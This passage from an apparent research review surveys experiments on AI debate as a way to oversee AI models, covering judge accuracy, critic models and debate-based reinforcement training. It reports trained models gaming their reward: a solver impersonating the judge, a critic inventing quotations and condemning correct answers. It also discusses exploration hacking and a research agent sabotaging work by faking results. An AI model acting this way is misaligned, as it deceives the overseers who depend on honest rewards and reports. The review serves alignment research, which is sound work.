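Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. The researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. When the panels had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Without that requirement, an outnumbered judge tended to yield to the majority whether or not its own answer was right. Outnumbered judges with true beliefs abandoned a right answer 25.8 percent of the time, while outnumbered judges with false beliefs adopted one 17.7 percent of the time.

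Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did improve through discussion, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The researchers had also given these judges different ages, backgrounds and other personal details, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference, as one would expect if copies of a model share its mistakes.

### AI models as judges

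AI judges without instructed beliefs started from a much higher level than people did, and debate had mixed effects on them:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only GPT-5.2's gain and the drop for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's drop narrowly missed significance, but its drop after consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, was significant.

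Instructing AI judges to hold false beliefs gave them more to learn, but the results remained mixed. Among these judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because each judge was told to answer from its assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that stayed wrong may only have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4o the personal details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters also knew the details, compared with 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without them.

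### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that would predict whether debate helps an AI judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic then decided whether to agree. Neither had to defend a position it rejected, and both could win. The judge saw the problem and the solution and had to decide whether the solution was correct.

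Elasky and colleagues scored judges by averaging two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often a judge who reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
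|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could when the judge saw only the solution. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

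The judges also tested the critic's objections against the problem where debate worked, but more often summarised what the speakers had said and chose between them where it failed. Since the two conditions went together in all five pairings, the experiment cannot show which of them matters more. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

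Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In 94 to 99 percent of cases, judges who read only the openings reached the same verdict as judges who also read the rebuttals. A good objection, such as an input that makes a program fail, may settle the matter at once. Where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

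In these pairings, the judge's score after a debate was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge could have done about as well by copying the critic's verdict. The debate passed the critic's ability on to the judge, which is useful when the critic is sincere. But we can learn little from these results about a critic who wants to mislead, which is the case that worried Irving and colleagues.

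### Letting the judge ask questions

A judge in an AI debate mostly relies on one debater to challenge the other. Letting the judge ask questions too has made little difference. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, people who could question the debaters after each round were exactly as accurate as people who only read the debate. AI judges did worse when a model questioned the debaters. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in preliminary tests and left the questions out.

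One likely reason is that the judge does not know what to ask. In Khan and colleagues' consultancy sessions, judges most often erred because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Aristotle's examiner had to know at least one thing that any expert must know, but a judge who has not read the story may not know even that much. A rival debater has read the story and can quote the missing passage without being asked.

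Questioning may help judges more in consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer, than in debate. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds of questions and answers made AI judges more accurate in consultancy, because consultants with wrong answers became less persuasive as the questioning went on. Extra rounds of debate did not improve accuracy, and they confused the weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that cutting three rounds to one had no significant effect in either format. Rahman and colleagues let every judge ask questions, in debate and consultancy alike, so their experiment cannot show how much the questions contributed.

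### Why the results conflict

The judges' prior knowledge explains much of the difference between these results. People judging questions about stories they couldn't read or unfamiliar technologies started not far from chance, and debate gave them facts they lacked. Most of the AI judges in the table above were right at least 85 percent of the time before they read anything, probably because the facts were in their training data. They could learn little from a debate, but it exposed them to a capable argument for the wrong answer.

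Debate does not always help judges who know little about the subject. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, weak AI judges answered 19.6 percent of graduate-level questions correctly on their own and 49.2 percent after a debate. The debate had narrowed several options to two, one of them correct, so choosing between them at random would have done as well. The judges scored 57.0 percent after reading separate arguments from two consultants, and would have scored 64.6 percent by always trusting the better model in each pair. A cooperative procedure reached 62.1 percent but required little judgment, since the judges almost always accepted whatever the two models had agreed on.

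A judge must therefore know less than the debaters but still be able to follow them. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this when nothing was hidden from the judges. Their weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate than without it. So did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was the same model as the debaters and had nothing to learn from them. Of the two judges in between, GPT-3.5 gained a little and Gemini Pro 1.0 did not gain significantly. The critic–judge gap is a more useful measure than general ability because someone can measure it on the task in question before relying on debate. Human judges are hard to place on a single scale of ability, since a person may know far less than a model about supersonic aircraft and still be better at noticing an evasion.

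Some of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from forcing half of the consultants to defend wrong answers. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges ended up right 84 percent of the time after hearing a consultant with the right answer and 37 percent of the time after hearing one with a wrong answer. If a share *c* of consultants had the right answer, the judges would be right

84*c* + 37(1 − *c*)

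percent of the time. At *c* = 0.5 this is about 60 percent, the actual result. It overtakes debate's 70 percent once *c* is above about 0.7, and a good model that chose its own answers might well be right that often. When Kenton and colleagues let models choose, they chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task. Consultancy then made judges at least about as accurate as debate did.

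The formula assumes that a consultant's mistakes are spread evenly, which makes consultancy look better than it is. A model that chooses its answer freely tends to be wrong on hard questions, where the judge is least able to notice. Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught many more of these mistakes in debate but also rejected some right answers. Whether debate is worth using therefore depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Forced advocacy also cannot explain the gains that Elasky and colleagues found, because nobody in their experiment had to defend an answer they rejected.

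Assigning positions to debaters may also make debate look safer than it is, because current models can argue poorly for answers they would not give themselves. Khan and colleagues noticed that models often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question repeatedly, in different words, to establish which side each model favoured. All four were more persuasive when they defended that side.

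This seems to support the idea that lying is hard, but another model that compared the arguments one by one rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. The debate judge may simply have shared the debaters' opinions, since it chose the same side in about 85 percent of the debates on a given question, whoever was arguing. People do not always favour sincere or true arguments either. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a single AI system was as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths if people had little confidence in their own answers. It was less able to argue people out of a truth they were already sure of.

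Things other than the evidence also sway judges. Khan and colleagues' AI judges preferred longer arguments, even poor ones, and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Carro and colleagues found that when debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of six pairings. Kenton and colleagues found that speaking in turn did not significantly change accuracy, but these findings can both hold. If the honest debater goes second half the time, a bias that adds ten percentage points to its chance of winning those debates and subtracts ten in the others leaves average accuracy unchanged, though it makes individual verdicts less fair.

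Some of these habits may come from training, since developers mostly train models to answer questions rather than to judge disputes. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on 569 debates between people. Training it only on which side was right made it a better judge, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning as well made it a worse one.

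## Training AI systems by debate

Most of the debaters in these experiments were not trained on whether they won or lost. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method that rewards AI systems for winning, across many thousands of debates. Such training makes a judge's mistakes more dangerous, because debaters can learn to exploit them. The judge who always misread one badly printed payment out of 1,024 would seldom reach a wrong verdict if neither debater knew about her mistake. But debaters rewarded whenever she sided with them would eventually come across that payment and learn to steer disputes towards it.

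### Learning from an AI judge

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and changes so that highly rewarded responses become more likely. For a mathematics problem, a computer can calculate the reward by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Research plans and advice have no list of correct answers, so developers can have another language model judge each response and use its verdict as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

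A model that learns this way may get better at the task. It may also learn reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well. Judge hacking is one form of reward hacking.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved school mathematics problems and learned from the verdicts of the same model acting as judge. The share of solutions that the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were right stayed at about 20 percent. The judge accepted 96 percent of right answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65 to 91 percent. A model learns to prefer right answers only if the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones, and that difference shrank from 31 percentage points to 6.

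A critic might preserve the advantage by pointing out the errors in wrong answers. The first attempts to train debaters tested something slightly different. Anthropic (2023) described a project in which debaters learned through self-play and the judge learned from questions with known answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate questions about stories the judge could not see, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only format tested in which stronger speakers significantly improved the judge's accuracy. But the experimenters chose which side each debater took, so training could improve the arguments without teaching the model to give right answers.

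### One training step

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its own answer. They used competition mathematics problems so that they could measure how often the model was right, but they kept the correct answers out of the debate training. One model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. A training step goes as follows:

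1. As Alice, the model reasons privately and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. As Bob, it reads the problem and the solution, but not Alice's private reasoning, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, solution and critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times. If it sides with Alice six times, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.
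4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded responses more likely. About half of the attempts train it as Alice and half as Bob.

The judge is frozen, so the debaters keep improving against a judge that never changes. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first response. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that Bob may therefore lie, as long as his attacks improve Alice's solutions.

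### What the critic changed

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on the true answers. The highest accuracy that each method reached on new problems was:

| Reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap:

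(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain is only two percentage points, measured across four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The more useful result is that, with a critic, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued, whereas without one it fell even as her reward kept rising. A developer who has no correct answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, and so cannot stop training at the right moment.

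The judge also stayed reliable for much longer. To measure this, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts *a* right and *b* wrong answers, and rejects *c* right and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

(*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*))

A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong ones scores 0, although it would give the correct verdict 66 percent of the time if 70 percent of the answers were right.

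Without a critic, Alice learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90 percent of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete. She also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice stopped impersonating them, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

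Some of this difference may come from slower training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) to a quarter and used only half of the attempts to train Alice. But slower training does not fully explain why her accuracy levelled off instead of falling. When they paired Alice and Bob from different stages of training, both seemed to have stopped improving after about 40 percent of the steps, and accuracy levelled off at about the same time.

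Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice obeyed at first, and once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, Alice learned to ignore the instruction, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This happened with and without a critic. The test is mild, since a goal acquired in earlier training might be much harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

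### When the critic hacks the judge

In preliminary runs without word limits, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but made it harder for Bob to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

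Even with the limits, Bob did not become an honest critic. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because he earned more by objecting. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for classifying solutions correctly, and he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. A critic can therefore recognise the truth and still struggle to persuade the judge.

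Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found that the critic came to dominate the debate more completely. They trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solutions became more accurate than with training on the judge's verdict alone, but less accurate than with training on the true answers. Yet in the longer of the two debate formats, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic, Bob, had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. Sometimes he first agreed that a solution seemed correct, then attacked it in his final turn, when Alice could no longer reply.

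Alice could improve while the judge got worse because her training depended on how her solutions scored relative to one another. The training algorithm used by Wells and colleagues runs eight debates on each problem and subtracts their average reward from each result. Suppose the judge accepts only 20 percent of right solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones, and half of the solutions are right. The average reward is 0.125, so right solutions average 0.075 above it and wrong ones 0.075 below. Training therefore still favors right solutions, although Alice usually loses. If Bob won every debate, all her solutions would receive zero reward and she could not learn from the rewards, which may help explain the collapse in the runs without word limits.

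### Does the critic need training?

In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) used a cheaper substitute for training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each, and had a weaker model score every pair. They then calculated what would happen if Alice drew *n* of her solutions at random and kept the one with the best score. If *N* solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that she keeps the one in place *r* is

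(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

If she draws ten times from 50 solutions, she has an 18 percent chance of keeping the judge's favourite, compared with 2 percent if she draws only once. Bob can choose his most damaging critiques in the same way.

On programming problems and formal proofs, Alice won more often but was right less often when her solutions were chosen by the judge's score alone. Adding Bob as a critic largely corrected this, but letting him choose his best critiques made no significant difference to her accuracy. These results conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which Alice did no better with a critic that did not learn than with no critic.

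| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Choosing among samples |
| Tasks | Hard mathematics | Easier mathematics | Programs, proofs and puzzles |
| Critique | Up to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words | No hidden reasoning beforehand |
| Alice's accuracy | Rose and stayed high | Rose | Rose in most tests |
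| Judge hacking | Much less than without a critic | Critic made the judge reject right answers | Less than without a critic |

Critique length may explain much of the disagreement between Kenton and Wells. Kenton's critic also took over when it could write at length, so in both experiments a critic without a length limit learned to bluff. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Kenton and colleagues think that Wells's model had nearly mastered its problems before training began. If most solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real mistakes to find and has to attack right answers. Wells and colleagues also show results from only one random seed, so chance may account for some of the difference.

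The dispute about training the critic may come down to how strongly Alice is optimized to beat the critic. Choosing the best of a few samples can only select behavior the model already shows sometimes, whereas over thousands of training steps Alice could learn new ways to get past a critic that never changes. Gould and colleagues suggest that a trained critic might start to help once Alice has learned to exploit an untrained one. They also tested only 28 problems in their main analysis, at a cost of roughly $500 each, so they could have missed a small benefit. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) suggests that the content of the disagreement matters more than whether the critic is a separate model. Removing that content, along with the supervision that depended on it, eliminated roughly half to two-thirds of the gain from training, while using a separate model as the opponent made little difference.

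Further rounds may help if the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. When Alice could reply to Bob's critique, she was nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and no reply. But Bob invented quotations from her solution, and she answered with accusations in capital letters.

Researchers have suggested several changes to the rules. Wells and colleagues propose penalising Bob if Alice can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Elasky and colleagues would reward critics for objections that the judge can check, rather than for disagreeing. Lechner and colleagues question whether debaters should compete, since they show that opposing debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones.

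### What a safety case would need

Suppose that debate training worked well. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show before relying on it. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in a particular use. Theirs is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The developers would have to defend four claims:

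1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim would be false if the system were exploration hacking, which means avoiding a successful strategy so that training does not reinforce it. For example, Bob might never try a kind of objection he wants to hide from people. His rewards would then level off as if he had run out of better moves. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the system is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. They say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees.

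For the second claim, developers cannot simply check the answers, because they need debate for questions they cannot answer themselves. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine a process that explores every argument and reply, with a human judgement at the end of each path. This would take far too much work to carry out. The developers would have to show that debate gives nearly the same results as this process, and that the process's results are mostly true.

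Obfuscated arguments threaten the first half of this, because they contain flaws that a full search would expose but neither debater can find. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate to handle them, so the system can give useful answers only to questions that have stable arguments. The second half depends on good human input. Random mistakes in that input should average out over training, but a system can learn to exploit systematic ones. The sketch also uses a model to imitate the human judges, so the developers must show that the imitation has no large systematic errors.

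Even a well-trained system may behave differently on new tasks, or may have pretended to be honest during training. To support the third claim, the developers would keep running debates about the system's answers and actions while it is in use, and keep training it on the results.

Further training can correct recurring bad behavior but cannot undo an action that has already caused a disaster, so the fourth claim limits the argument to low-stakes settings. If one decision can do at most *ρ* of damage, and the system makes *k* decisions before the next round of training, then *ρ* × *k* must be small compared with everything at stake. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1 percent are bad, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about those ten, including that the agent coordinates them. The company is probably safe if sabotage takes fifty bad actions, but it is not safe if one is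 enough to release a dangerous program.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. Experiments since then support parts of it at most. Kenton's debaters seemed to stop improving, but this does not show they had found the best strategies. The mathematics problems had clear answers, whereas many research questions do not. Still, a low-stakes argument could be valuable if it let developers safely use AI systems for research on controlling more dangerous ones.

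### Mistakes that judges share

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) identify five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI: biased and context-sensitive judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. They want cognitive and social scientists to study these problems because every stage of alignment training depends on human judgement.

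In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decide who was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any one style.

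Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so their figure may exaggerate the usual effect of such rhetoric. But training also selects whatever sways the judge, so it could produce rhetoric at least as effective. Only one side used the manipulative style in each debate, and we do not know whether the effects would cancel out if both sides learned it.

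Majority votes improved the human verdicts described in the previous section, but they can also amplify a bias that jurors share. Suppose a case is evenly balanced and manipulation gives one side a 58.6 percent chance of winning each juror's vote. If 101 jurors vote independently, that side wins the majority about 96 percent of the time.

AI jurors share their mistakes to a much greater degree. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of copies of Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test. If *m* jurors' errors have a correlation of *c*, their average vote is about as informative as that of

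*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*)

independent jurors. With a correlation of 0.95, nine jurors are worth about 1.05. For the same reason, asking one judge eight times, as Kenton and colleagues did, gives a smoother reward but does not remove the judge's systematic errors. Mixing models from different developers did not make the errors independent either.

Training can also lead all the judges on a jury to make the same mistakes. After one round of training in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not unanimously accepted before. Of these, 117 were accepted by none of the judges before training.

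Another approach is to design the debate to tolerate some human errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people judge a small share of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. In its protocol, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob may tamper with some of the human answers. This should favour arguments that do not depend on any small set of answers being right. But the protocol needs a limit on how often people are wrong, which researchers would have to establish by experiment for the kinds of question the debaters will ask people.
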